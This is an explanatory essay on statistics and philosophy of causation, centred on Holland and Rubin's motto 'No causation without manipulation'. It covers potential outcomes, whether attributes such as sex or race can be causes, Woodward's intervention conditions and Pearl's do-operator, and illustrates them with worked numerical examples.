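# "No causation without manipulation": Holland's motto and causal claims from observational data

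## What the motto says and the model behind it

"No causation without manipulation" is a motto from statistics about what can count as a cause. Paul Holland wrote in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that he and another statistician, Donald Rubin, had made it up. He explained the idea in the same paper: "causes are only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments." A drug or a reading programme qualifies because someone could provide it or withhold it. In Holland's view, a pupil's race or sex does not qualify, because it is an attribute of the pupil and not something that could happen to her.

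The words "in principle" mean that Holland required only a description of the experiment, even if no one had run it or ever would. He knew that practical and ethical obstacles rule out many experiments that are easy to describe. Jim Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, says that an analyst working with observational data must therefore name a manipulation that someone could hypothetically carry out.

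Holland did not intend the motto as a ban on drawing causal conclusions without an experiment, though it is easily read that way. Understanding why requires the model that he and Rubin were working with, which is simple but has to be set out exactly.

### Origins

The model predates the motto and goes back to a 1923 paper on field trials of crop varieties by the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman, which appeared in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman imagined an urn for each variety, containing one ball for every plot in the field. Each ball was labeled with the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. Drawing a ball from one urn makes the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others, because we cannot also observe what a plot sown with one variety would have yielded with another.

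Few people noticed Neyman's 1923 definition. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) reports that models of this type appeared in prestigious statistics journals by the 1930s but were not widely adopted until the 1980s. When Holland looked in 1986 for the earliest explicit statement of the idea, he traced it back only to a paper Neyman had presented in 1935. Rubin told Li and Mealli (2014), in *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin*, that he did not know of the 1923 definition until the translation came out.

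Rubin's contribution was to extend the idea beyond experiments. As a student at Harvard, he had learned from William Cochran to treat an experiment as a missing-data problem, in which the missing data are each unit's outcomes under the treatments it did not get. He found it odd that nobody looked at other studies that way. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, advised researchers to randomise whenever possible, but judged it reasonable, and often necessary, to estimate causal effects from carefully controlled nonrandomised data.

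Some later writers trace the motto to a 1975 paper by Rubin. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) credits it to him alone, and *Labour by Design* (2022) calls it Rubin's 1975 dictum, which Holland echoed. Holland remembered inventing it with Rubin, and his list of references does not include the 1975 paper. Both accounts could be true. Holland made the phrase famous with his own paper, which he first drafted for a lecture to the American Statistical Association in August 1985 and published in the association's journal in December 1986. He called the framework "Rubin's model"; most people now call it the Rubin Causal Model, or simply potential outcomes.

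### Units, treatments and potential outcomes

A unit is the person, plot or object on which a cause may act, at a given time. *Causality*, a draft chapter of Imbens and Rubin's textbook (2010), counts you with a headache tonight and you with a headache next week as two different units. A treatment is a condition to which a unit could be exposed, and it always has an alternative, the control. Holland thought that general discussions of causation paid too little attention to this alternative. "A causes B" is short for "A causes B compared with something else", and the claim is incomplete until someone specifies what that is.

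Each unit has one potential outcome for each treatment. Write t for the treatment, c for the control and u for the unit. Then Yt(u) is the value the outcome would take if u received t, and Yc(u) the value it would take if u received c. The causal effect of t on u, relative to c, is the difference:

Yt(u) − Yc(u)

Suppose you take an aspirin and an hour later your headache has gone. If it would have gone anyway, the two potential outcomes are the same and the aspirin had no effect on you, even if it seemed to work. A causal effect compares two outcomes for the same unit at the same moment, so it is not the change from before to after. It also does not depend on which treatment you actually took. When Li and Mealli asked Rubin whether he thought potential outcomes exist as fixed quantities within people, he answered that he regards potential outcomes as a device for causal inference.

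The motto follows from that subtraction. Unless both Yt(u) and Yc(u) can be defined, at least in principle, "the effect of t on u" has no value, not even an unknown one. *Labour by Design* states that the notation can be interpreted only if one can, in principle, manipulate the treatment for at least some part of the population.

Writing Yt(u) also means assuming that the outcome for u depends only on the treatment u receives, not on what anyone else receives. Vaccines are the standard counterexample. Imbens and Rubin point out that your own vaccination is superfluous if everyone around you is already immune, but it may matter a great deal if nobody is. Rubin calls this condition the stable unit treatment value assumption. It also requires that each treatment come in only one version, or in versions that all lead to the same outcome.

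Holland's model concerns the effects of causes. He thought it a mistake for a theory of causation to start with an effect and look for *the* cause of it. Bacteria may be called the cause of a disease until someone finds that their toxins cause it, and then that certain chemical reactions do. Rubin was more dismissive, telling Li and Mealli that this search was a topic for cocktail conversation. A man's death from lung cancer can be attributed to his smoking, to his parents' smoking, or to his grandparents' living in North Carolina, where everyone smoked. The effect of smoking compared with not smoking involves no such regress, though it may be hard to measure.

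### The Fundamental Problem and two ways round it

Nobody can observe both Yt(u) and Yc(u) on the same unit, so nobody can observe a causal effect. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The child has a test score at the end of the year, but no score for the same year on the standard programme.

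Even when someone flicks a switch and a light comes on, the conclusion that the switch caused it rests on the assumption that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, one flick would prove very little. Holland called relying on such assumptions the scientific solution. A physicist assumes that equipment behaves today as it did yesterday, or that two carefully prepared samples are alike in every way that matters, and so uses one as a substitute for the other. Careful work can make such an assumption convincing but cannot prove it.

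The statistical solution gives up on the single unit and asks about a population. The average causal effect, T, is the mean of the individual effects, and because the mean of a difference is the difference of the means,

T = E(Yt) − E(Yc)

where E stands for the average over all units. The gain is that different units can now supply the two halves. Those that receive t carry information about the first term and those that receive c about the second.

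An average effect can hide large effects on individuals. A drug that adds four years to the lives of half its patients and takes four from the rest has an average effect of zero. Neyman and R. A. Fisher, the founder of the modern theory of experimental design, quarrelled over this point in 1935. Neyman wanted to test whether average crop yields differed and found effects on single plots "uninteresting and academic". Fisher wanted to test the hypothesis that the treatment made no difference to any plot.

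What a researcher can compute directly is something else again. Let S record which treatment each unit received. The prima facie effect is the observed difference between the two groups:

TPF = E(Yt | S = t) − E(Yc | S = c)

The vertical bar means "among the units for which". E(Yt) is the average of Yt over all units, while E(Yt | S = t) is the average over only those that got the treatment, and the two need not be equal. The prima facie causal effect is an association and may or may not equal T. Holland adapted the name from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, for whom a prima facie cause was an earlier event positively associated with a later one.

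### Four patients

This example uses invented figures for four patients, with years of survival as the outcome. The figures include both potential outcomes for every patient, which no real study has.

| Patient | Yt | Yc | Causal effect | Received | Observed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | treatment | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | treatment | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | control | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | control | 1 |

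The treatment adds two years to every patient's life, so T is 2. But a researcher sees only the last two columns. The treated patients survive 8 years on average and the untreated patients 2, so the prima facie effect is 8 − 2 = 6, three times the true effect.

The surplus of 4 is in the Yc column. Without treatment, patients 1 and 2 would have lived 7 and 5 years, an average of 6. Patients 3 and 4, who did go without, lived 3 years and 1, an average of 2. The two groups would have differed by 4 years if nobody had treated anyone. Holland gives the general relation for the case where, as here, every unit has the same effect:

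TPF = T + {E(Yc | S = t) − E(Yc | S = c)}

With the figures put in, that is 6 = 2 + (6 − 2). The researcher cannot observe the first term in the parentheses because it is based entirely on outcomes that never happened. The error can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. If patients 3 and 4 had received the treatment instead, the averages would have been 4 years for the treated and 6 for the untreated, and the treatment would have appeared to shorten life by two years.

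When effects vary from unit to unit, the first term on the right becomes the average effect among the treated, and the term in braces doesn't change. Imbens and Rubin give an example of this kind, also with four patients, who would survive two years longer on average with surgery than with a drug. A doctor with perfect foresight gives each patient whichever treatment is better for that patient. The surgical patients then survive a year less, on average, than those on the drug, so a casual observer would conclude that the drug was the better treatment for people like these.

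If the doctor in the table gave the treatment to the two healthier patients, then health influenced both who received the treatment and how long they lived. Health would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes the prima facie effect differ from the causal effect. Imbens and Rubin mention that people at high risk may be more likely to get flu shots, which could make the vaccine look worse than it is in a plain comparison of people with and without the shot. An investigator who assigns treatments at random has reason to expect no systematic difference of this sort, because a coin toss does not depend on anyone's health.

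Investigators often want to learn the effects of a treatment that they cannot impose on people or withhold from them. Holland, using Cochran's definition, calls this an observational study. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a primer for stroke researchers, applies Rubin's framework to such studies. Each patient has one potential outcome with standard ambulance care and another with care from a mobile stroke unit, but the records contain only one of them.

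### Meaning and evidence

Most disputes about the motto are easier to follow if we separate what a causal claim means from what evidence can support it. The claim that the treatment gave patient 1 two more years means that patient 1's outcome is 9 years with the treatment and 7 without it, and it means this whether or not patient 1 ever received the treatment. Whether someone who has only the last two columns of the table could ever arrive at the figure 2 is a question about evidence. Imbens and Rubin make the same distinction. Defining a causal effect requires only a thought experiment about the manipulation, while estimating one requires knowledge, or an assumption, about how the units came to receive their treatments.

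The motto answers the question about meaning. A case from Rubin's early work raised only that question. As a student, he helped the sociologist Robert Althauser use matched samples to compare dropout rates among Black and white students at Temple University. Rubin kept telling him that the comparison was inherently descriptive and not causal. He was objecting that nobody had described a manipulation, not that the matching was poor. As he later told Li and Mealli, "If you are not talking about intervention, you can't talk about causality."

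Holland explicitly held that the notion of cause is the same in observational studies as in experiments. The two differ in how much control the investigator has over who receives which treatment. So a claim about a drug's effect is as meaningful when it rests on hospital records as when it rests on a trial, and the motto does not rule it out, though the records may not be good enough to support it. Holland thought causal inference was impossible only "without making untested assumptions", and he thought this was true in the laboratory as well. He credited the model with bringing these assumptions into the open, where an analyst can look for ways to test them at least in part.

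Neyman and Rubin defined a causal effect in the same way but disagreed about what could count as evidence for one. While visiting Berkeley in the mid-1970s, Rubin suggested to Neyman over lunch that potential outcomes were the obvious way to set up causal problems in observational studies as well as in experiments. Neyman had invented potential outcomes fifty years earlier but did not mention it. By Rubin's recollection, he replied that causality was far too speculative without randomisation and proposed that they talk about astronomy instead.

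## Holland's argument that attributes cannot be causes

Rubin objected to the comparison of dropout rates at Temple University because nobody had described a manipulation. Holland made the stronger claim that nobody could describe one for a student's race or sex. He built this into the model by requiring every unit to be "potentially exposable to any one of the causes", whether or not anyone could arrange the exposure in practice.

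### The argument in four steps

The parts of the argument are scattered through the 1986 paper. Put together, they run as follows.

1. A causal effect is the difference between two potential outcomes of the same unit.
2. A unit has both potential outcomes only if it could have been exposed to either condition.
3. A unit cannot change an attribute and remain the same unit.
4. So an attribute has no causal effect on any unit, and a statement that appears to report one reports only an association.

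Holland wrote S(u) for the treatment that unit u received, which could have been different, and A(u) for a property of u, which could not. If A is sex and Y is an exam score, every woman has a score as a woman, Ya(u), and every man has a score as a man, Yb(u). Nobody has both, so the difference Ya(u) − Yb(u) does not exist for anyone. The only possible comparison is between the women's scores and the men's. Holland therefore thought that a diagram with an arrow from an attribute to an outcome was meaningless.

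Holland's argument depends on the claim that a unit cannot change an attribute and remain the same unit, although it looks like a proof from the notation alone. His stated reason is that attributes are functions, and a function gives each unit only one value. But S, which records whether each pupil had coaching, is a function too. If having one actual value per pupil were enough to disqualify a variable, coaching would be disqualified along with sex. Coaching can be a cause because Holland lets Yt(u) stand for the score that an uncoached pupil *would have got* with coaching. He allows no such score for a woman had she been a man, and the algebra cannot justify treating the two cases differently.

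### Three sentences about an exam

Holland applied his view to three explanations of why a student did well on an exam: she is a woman, she studied for it, and her teacher coached her.

Holland found the coaching sentence easy to interpret. It means that she would have done less well if her teacher had not coached her, so it compares two potential outcomes even though the speaker mentions only one. He took the sentence about being a woman to mean only that women did better on the exam, in some sense, than men.

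Studying gave Holland trouble because it is voluntary. An experimenter could prevent the student from studying, but the claim would then be about something done to her, like the coaching claim. An experimenter could also define studying as so many hours of "nose in book", but Holland thought this would just be an attribute to measure. He called applying the model to the sentence about studying "problematical and not easily resolved", and added that much of human activity raises the same difficulty.

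Yet later in the same paper he treated studying as a cause. In his example, an experimenter encourages some students but not others to study certain material, records who studied, and then tests everyone. His diagram includes an arrow from studying to the test score. The encouraged students still decide for themselves whether to study. A student who studied could have decided not to and still been the same student, so studying meets the requirement that S(u) could have been different. But the experimenter cannot impose studying. The motto is therefore stricter than the model if "could be a treatment" means that someone else must be able to administer it.

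Holland's next example is harder to defend. The social scientists Saris and Stronkhorst had used "Scholastic achievement affects the choice of secondary school" to illustrate a causal hypothesis. Holland said this confused attributes with causes, because he found it hard to conceive of achievement as a treatment in an experiment. He quoted the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who thought it "epistemological nonsense" to say that one trait of a person causes another.

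The philosopher Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, used the example to argue against Holland. Primary school results help determine which secondary schools will admit a pupil, so there are very good reasons to think they affect her choice. If Holland's model excludes that effect, Marcellesi argued, then it excludes some genuine causes.

Holland also uses two different tests in this example. He excluded sex on the ground that changing it would produce a different unit. That argument does not apply to a pupil's marks, since a girl who did worse after being ill for a term would be the same girl. He excluded achievement only because he could not picture the experiment, but a teacher could tutor some pupils for a year, or an official could alter the marks that secondary schools see. These experiments might well have different effects on school choice. That is a reason to ask what "achievement"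 means in the hypothesis, but it does not show that achievement could not have been different.

### What "in principle" allows

Holland's rule allows as a cause anything that could "in principle" be a treatment, but he did not say how broadly he meant the phrase. It might cover only experiments that people can carry out, any experiment that the laws of nature permit, or any experiment that someone can describe without contradiction.

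Holland rejected the narrowest reading, because he allowed for experiments that no one would ever try. That reading would make causation depend on technology, so that a gene variant would have become a cause of disease only when biologists learned to edit genes. It would also disqualify ordinary claims in the natural sciences. Marini and Singer (1988), in *Causality in the Social Sciences*, cite the remark that meteorologists subject even the Rocky Mountains to "conceptual manipulation" when they claim that Denver would get more snow if the mountains were lower.

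Marcellesi tested the wider readings with a thought experiment, which assumes that a person's race depends on biological factors and on surroundings, including social and cultural ones. Thirty days after conception, an experimenter assigns both at random by altering the embryos' genes and swapping the embryos between mothers. The experiment would be morally objectionable and is beyond present technology, but Holland had said that such obstacles do not count. The experiment seems to break no law of nature, and its description contains no contradiction.

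Marcellesi noted that the experiment does not assign race at all if race depends partly on who one's biological parents are. Someone who also holds that nobody could have had different biological parents can then say that no experiment could assign race. The table gives the verdicts on each reading and adds a stronger force of gravity, a case allowed only on the widest reading.

| Supposed cause | People could do it | Laws of nature permit it | Free of contradiction |
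|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching for an exam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower Rocky Mountains | No | Yes | Yes |
| A stronger force of gravity | No | No | Yes |
| Race, if genes and surroundings fix it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Race, if parentage fixes it and nobody could have had other parents | No | No | No |

The narrowest reading rules out race as a cause, whatever race is, but it also rules out the mountains. On the wider readings, whether race can be a cause depends on what race is and on what makes someone the same person, neither of which can be answered with statistics. Holland's phrase "difficult to conceive" suggests the widest reading, on which his argument that scholastic achievement cannot be a cause is weakest.

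### Objections and replies

The journal printed Holland's paper with comments by Rubin, Cox, the philosopher Clark Glymour and the economist Clive Granger, along with Holland's rejoinder. Marini and Singer saw no reason to exclude attributes as causes, and they wrote that most of the commentators (Glymour, Granger and Rubin) took the same view.

Granger's position is no surprise, since he defined a cause by whether it improves prediction, and an attribute can do that. Rubin is an odd name on the list because he had helped coin the motto and titled his comment "Which Ifs Have Causal Answers". Marcellesi also reports that in 2011 Rubin and Greiner described attempts to infer the causal effects of traits such as race as incoherent. Cox is not on the list. In a 1958 book he had defined a true treatment effect in almost the same way as Holland, and Cox and Wermuth later recommended Holland's paper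 as the best introduction to Rubin's work.

Not everyone accepts that a causal effect has to be a difference between two potential outcomes of one unit. Marini and Singer draw on the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who analysed a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, though other sets would also suffice. A short circuit burns down a house only if something flammable is nearby and there is no sprinkler system, and an overturned oil stove could have burned it down instead. On this analysis, a standing property of the house can be part of the set, as the short circuit is. Holland could reply that he said he was analysing only one kind of cause, Aristotle's efficient cause, the force that brings a change about. That is a fair reply, but then his argument does not apply to anyone who uses "cause" in a wider sense.

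Marini and Singer also complained that Holland and other statisticians were letting measurement problems determine what counts as a cause. In their view, the meaning of causality comes first, and the subject matter then determines what evidence to look for. Their complaint does not quite describe Holland's argument. He counted a drug as a cause even though he held that nobody can measure its effect on a single patient. He excluded attributes because he thought their effects were undefined, not because they were unmeasurable. The complaint fits his starting point better. He wrote that he emphasised measuring the effects of causes because this was something statistics could contribute, and he took his model from experiments because they were the simplest setting.

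Marcellesi raises a more damaging objection. He accepts that causal effects compare potential outcomes but denies that potential outcomes require a possible experiment. The comparison makes sense only if the unit could have been unexposed, and he sees no reason why that possibility should depend on an experiment that could bring it about. He proposes replacing the motto with "No causation without counterfactual states".

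Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal models, argued along similar lines in *Causation without Manipulation* (2015), a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He gave the example "Mary would not have gotten pregnant had she been a man". Most people would accept this without knowing what else in the world would have had to be different. They hesitate over the claim that Mary's salary would be higher if she were a man, because her education and self-esteem, which affect salary, might also have been different. Pearl answered that a fully specified model includes the effect of gender on each of these things, so the question has a definite answer relative to the model, whether or not anyone can manipulate gender.

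The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, whom Pearl quotes, still gives a reason to hesitate. We can easily imagine a patient taking pill A instead of pill B with everything else unchanged, but it is much harder to imagine what else would have had to be different for yesterday's temperature to have been 30 degrees instead of 40. A reader of Pearl's post asked how anyone could fully specify a model when nobody can imagine what else would be different if Mary were a man. Pearl replied that the modeller must judge which variables are relevant, and that no one can predict the effect of a cause with unspecified side effects. Pearl's argument shows that Mary's salary as a man can have a definite value within a model, but whether it has one for the actual Mary depends on whether the model is right about her.

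Holland defended least his claim that a unit cannot change an attribute and remain the same unit. Marcellesi argues that the claim's defenders have only one justification for applying it to race, that race could not be a treatment in an experiment. This would make the argument circular, since race's being an attribute was supposed to explain why it cannot be a treatment. A defender could break the circle with an independent account of personal identity, such as one on which nobody could have developed from a different embryo. Even this account would not show that race cannot be a treatment, since the embryo in Marcellesi's experiment is the same one throughout.

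Other defenders of the motto do not rely on identity. In *Causation and Manipulation II*, a post on a Harvard statistics blog, Hainmueller explains Rubin and Holland's position by saying that the manipulation is ill-defined. When someone speaks of the effect of gender, it is unclear whether they mean the effect of surgery or of something else. This argument is easier to defend than the one about identity, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because it excludes a causal claim only until someone makes the claim clear. The identity argument excludes any property that a unit could not have lacked, however carefully one describes it.

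What counts as an attribute also depends on the choice of unit. Marini and Singer observe that sex and race hardly ever change in an individual, but the proportion of women among managers can change, and the nature of interaction in the workplace may change with it. If the unit is a firm, it could have had a different share of women in its management by hiring other people, so Holland's argument does not exclude that share as a cause.

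The conclusion that causal statements about attributes are really statements of association does not follow from the earlier steps, even if all of them are true. Someone who claims that a student did well because she is a woman may be talking nonsense, but is not just reporting that women scored higher. The speaker could accept the difference in scores and still withdraw the explanation on learning that the women in the class had studied more. As Glymour commented in 1986, when people talk in a way that does not fit a philosophical analysis and still understand each other, "there is something going on that the analysis has not caught" (quoted in Kellermann, *Causation and Manipulation IV*).

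Kellermann accepted Holland's definition and looked for a way to keep studying attributes. An investigator could randomise whether people apply for a particular job, then estimate the average effect separately for men and women and compare them. Each figure is a causal effect in Holland's sense, and Kellermann thought the difference between them was worth knowing even though it is not a causal effect itself.

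### Effects of causes and causes of effects

All three exam sentences begin with a result and offer a cause for it. Holland's theory instead goes from a given cause to its effects, although he considered the search for the causes of effects scientifically worthwhile.

Holland's regress from bacteria to toxins to chemical reactions is one reason to be wary of asking for *the* cause. Another is that the answer depends on what people take for granted. Marini and Singer give the example of a hammer breaking the glass of a watch. Ordinarily we would blame the hammer. But if this happened during a routine test in a watch factory, we would blame a flaw in the glass, because every watch in the test is hit and the blow cannot explain why only this one broke. People therefore naturally cite attributes when they explain why something happened, and less often when they consider what a proposed action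 would do.

Holland's choice leaves out questions that many people need to answer. For example, criminal courts ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Marini and Singer quote a legal textbook's example in which one man's shot grazes the victim and a second man then shoots him dead. The first shot is not a cause of the death, because the victim would have died in the same way without it.

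Even a perfect experiment may not settle such a question about an individual. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of every 100 patients die with a drug and 20 of every 100 die without it, so the drug causes a net ten additional deaths per 100 patients. Now suppose one patient took the drug and died. If the drug never saves anyone, 20 of the 30 who died would have died anyway, and the chance that it killed him is one in three. But the death rates would be the same if the drug killed 30 people who would otherwise have lived and saved 20 who would otherwise have died, and then it certainly killed him. The experiment correctly measures the drug's average effect, but we cannot use it to determine which of these descriptions is true.

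The question still has a meaning in Holland's model because it concerns the outcome the dead patient would have had without the drug. Answering it requires knowing how the two potential outcomes are related in the same person, which a comparison of group averages does not show.

### A fact about causation or a use of the word

Holland presented his restriction partly as a proposal. He wrote that he was putting his position "as bluntly and as contentiously as possible", and he welcomed the restriction because it "gives more specificity to the meaning of the word cause". He also claimed, more broadly, that the theories of Suppes and Granger failed to capture what is essential to causation and that Rubin's model succeeded.

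Holland's argument does not establish the larger claim. If a causal effect compares two potential outcomes of one unit, and an attribute is something the unit could not have lacked, then it follows almost directly from these definitions that attributes have no causal effects. But Holland offered little beyond the difficulty of imagining an experiment to show that sex, race or scholastic achievement is an attribute in that sense. The restriction is best understood as a stipulation that has to be justified by its usefulness.

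The philosopher James Woodward argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* that asking what experiment would correspond to a causal claim is a good way to find out what someone means by it. His example is the claim that being female causes a person to suffer discrimination in hiring or pay. This could mean that a sex change would alter an applicant's prospects if her qualifications stayed the same. More plausibly, it could mean that changing an employer's belief about her sex would alter them. It could also mean that the gap between men and women would shrink if changes in law and custom removed biased practices, which is the reading Woodward attributes to Holland. These three experiments would probably have different results, and Woodward sees no reason to accept only Holland's reading.

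In their textbook, Imbens and Rubin also define a causal effect by a thought experiment about a manipulation. A researcher who cannot describe the manipulation has not yet specified what she wants to estimate. Used this way, the restriction makes research questions more precise without settling what causes are. In the school choice example, Holland would have done better to ask Saris and Stronkhorst whether they meant the marks themselves or the learning behind them than to tell them that achievement could not be a cause.

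## Manipulation, intervention and the do-operator

Holland thought of a cause as something an experimenter could give to a unit or withhold from it. Some philosophers had already tried to define causation by what people can do, but they ran into difficulties that led later writers to replace the experimenter with the idea of an intervention. An intervention is a change in a variable that comes from outside the system and affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. It can be made by a person or happen by accident, as when a book falls off a shelf.

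### Causes as recipes

In a 1955 paper, the philosopher Douglas Gasking compared causal knowledge to a recipe. A piece of iron glows when it is hot enough, and the heat and the glow occur together, so we cannot tell from their timing which is the cause. Gasking answered that people have a general technique for making things hot, putting them on a fire, which also makes iron glow, but have no general technique for making things glow. He concluded that heat is the cause because people produce the glow by producing the heat.

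Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, wrote out Gasking's conditions in logical notation and found that they have the unacceptable consequence that no effect could ever cause anything else. The conditions require a cause to be something that people can produce in anything by a general technique, and an effect to be something that they cannot, so nothing can be both. The iron example fails too, because any object glows if it gets hot enough, so glowing would not count as an effect.

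The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed in 1971 that p is a cause of q if we could bring about q by doing p, or prevent q by suppressing p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* quotes his shorter version: "I could bring about q, if I could do (so that) p".

Critics objected that this is circular, since to bring something about is to cause it. Von Wright replied that an action does not cause its own result. If a window stays shut, nobody has opened it, so the window's opening is logically part of the action. This logical connection holds for the phrase "opening the window", but the person's arm movement still causes the window to open. As Strandin notes, von Wright accepted this when he considered the movement as a physical event. His reply therefore shows only that we can describe the action without mentioning the causal relation.

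Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed another solution in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). On their view, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They compared causation to colour. A child learns the word "red" from samples, without a definition, and Menzies and Price thought that people learn what it is to bring something about in a similar way. Everyone has the experience of achieving one thing by doing another, and having that experience doesn't require a concept of cause.

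### The San Francisco earthquake

The other standard objection to these agency theories is that they make causation depend on human powers. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can move a continental plate.

Menzies and Price chose the earthquake example themselves. They argued that when an agent can use one event to bring about another, it is because the situation has certain intrinsic features, which are not themselves causal. If another situation has the same features, we can infer that it also contains a cause and an effect, even if nobody can act on it. Seismologists can move the parts of an artificial simulation that resembles the real plates in the essential respects, so we can say that friction caused the earthquake.

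In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward explains why this reply has a problem. A small model can closely resemble the real thing and still behave differently, because processes that the model leaves out become important at full scale. We can learn about the earthquake from the simulation only if the same causal processes operate in both. But then Menzies and Price need the notion of a causal process to explain the resemblance, which they can't assume when they are trying to define causation.

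Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, answers that Woodward has the same problem. Everyone believes there are causes inside the sun, where no one will ever intervene, and Woodward also has to rely on some similarity between the sun and places where people can intervene. Buzzoni (2014), in *The Agency Theory of Causality, Anthropomorphism, and Simultaneity*, adds that scientists face a similar uncertainty whenever they apply the result of an ordinary experiment outside the laboratory. These are good points about evidence, but they do not answer the objection to the definition. Woodward can say that the similarity is causal because he does not claim to define causation in non-causal terms.

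Price now prefers to give up that claim too. He would rather explain why creatures who act came to talk about causes than say what causation is. He compares "cause" to "foreigner", because foreigners are real but who counts as one depends on who is speaking. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that the agency theory is incomplete even as an account of how people talk, because the link between agency and causation does not cover all the conditions under which people use causal language.

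Saying only that the earthquake would have been different *if* people had been able to move the plates doesn't help either. It doesn't require anyone to have that power, but it still treats a free human action as the right test of a cause. Someone might freely set a barometer's needle to "low" whenever she learned that the air pressure was low. Storms would still tend to follow low readings, although the needle has no effect on the weather. Price concedes Woodward's point that not every free action is an intervention.

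### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward's solution was to list the conditions an action must meet to serve as a test, without referring to action in the conditions themselves. Let X be whether a patient takes a drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and I whatever determines who takes the drug. I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions, which Woodward labels M1 to M4.

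- M1: I alone determines X. This excludes a trial in which some patients in the control group buy the drug for themselves.
- M2: I does not directly affect Y by a route that bypasses X. This excludes the placebo effect, in which being given a pill helps patients recover although the drug in it does nothing.
- M3: I does not result from anything that also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. This excludes a doctor who gives the drug to the healthier patients, as in the table of four patients.
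- M4: I leaves all the other causes of Y as they were, except any that lie on the path from I through X to Y. This excludes a trial in which the treated patients also move to a ward with better nursing.

On this account, roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The conditions for an intervention do not require a human agent, so a natural event can meet them. A book that falls and jams the barometer's needle at "low" would be an intervention on the reading. A gust of wind that did the same might not be, because low pressure can cause both windy weather and storms.

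Researchers can also learn from changes that do not meet the first condition. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines studied "soft" interventions, which add a new influence on X without removing the old ones. For example, an experimenter might give randomly chosen people money on top of their usual income.

Woodward's conditions can fail when one variable cannot change without another. Friend (2021), in *Intervening on time derivatives*, uses the example of a police speed gun, whose reading depends on a car's velocity and not on its distance. To test whether velocity directly causes the reading, Woodward would change the velocity while separate interventions hold everything else fixed, including the car's position. But a car that goes faster ends up somewhere else, so the conditions wrongly imply that velocity is not a cause of the reading. Friend would relax the conditions and keep the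 idea that causes are what we can change to change their effects.

### Why the account is circular but not empty

Woodward's four conditions are all about what causes what, so they can't teach someone what causation is unless that person already has some idea of it. Woodward admits this, and even thinks that critics who called manipulability theories circular understated their case, because an intervention I has to meet several causal conditions besides causing X.

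His defence is that none of the conditions requires us to know whether X causes Y. An investigator may know that a coin toss decided who took the drug, and that the toss could affect recovery only through the drug, without knowing whether the drug works. If the patients who took it recover more often, she can combine this correlation with the causal facts she already knew to learn that the drug works. If this were impossible, experiments could not teach us anything about causes.

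Woodward's account also conflicts with other theories, so it is not empty. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. Watering would have saved it, so on Woodward's account the failure to water caused the death. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe held that a continuous process must connect a cause to its effect and transfer energy or something similar. No such process connects the gardener's failure to the plant's death, so on a simple version of their theory the failure was not a cause.

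There is still a regress, because explaining what it means for the coin toss to cause a patient to take the drug requires mentioning an intervention on the coin toss, and the same question arises about that intervention. Strandin concludes that Woodward's account is viciously circular as a definition of causation, but keeps part of it as a theory of how people learn about causes by intervening. The circularity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define causation in non-causal terms. It matters less for the dispute about the motto, because Holland did not attempt such a definition either. His model relies on the idea of exposing a unit to a treatment, which is already causal.

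### Pearl's equations and the do-operator

Judea Pearl gives interventions a mathematical form. He describes a system with structural equations, one for each variable, and each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and an error term that stands for everything the model leaves out. For air pressure (Z), a barometer's reading (X) and the occurrence of a storm (Y), the equations are:

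Z = U₁

X = f(Z, U₂)

Y = g(Z, U₃)

The order matters because the second equation means that pressure determines the reading, not the reverse. Pearl also assumes that one of these mechanisms can be disrupted without disrupting the others.

To represent an intervention that sets the barometer reading to "low", Pearl replaces the second equation with X = low and leaves the other two unchanged. He writes this operation as do(X = low). In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, it removes the arrow from pressure to the barometer.

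Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose pressure is low on 30% of days, storms follow 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days, and the barometer is right 95% of the time, whatever the pressure. Over 2,000 typical days, we would expect the following:

| Pressure | Barometer reads | Days | Days followed by a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 570 | 456 |
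| Low | High | 30 | 24 |
| High | Low | 70 | 7 |
| High | High | 1,330 | 133 |

The barometer reads low on 640 days, and storms follow 463 of them. So

P(storm | X = low) = 463/640 ≈ 0.72

Now suppose that someone fixes the needle at "low" for all 2,000 days. The pressure is still low on 600 days and high on 1,400, because the needle does not affect it. Storms follow 480 of the low-pressure days and 140 of the high-pressure days, a total of 620. So

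P(storm | do(X = low)) = 620/2,000 = 0.31

If someone fixes the barometer's needle at "low" or "high", the probability of a storm is the overall frequency of storms. A low reading is a reason to expect a storm only if nobody has set it.

Storms follow 157 of the 1,360 days with high readings, or about 12%. The rate after low readings is about 61 percentage points higher, and this difference is what Holland calls the prima facie effect. The average causal effect of the reading is zero, and pressure is the confounder. If someone could set the pressure itself, the chance of a storm would be 0.8 under do(Z = low) and 0.1 under do(Z = high).

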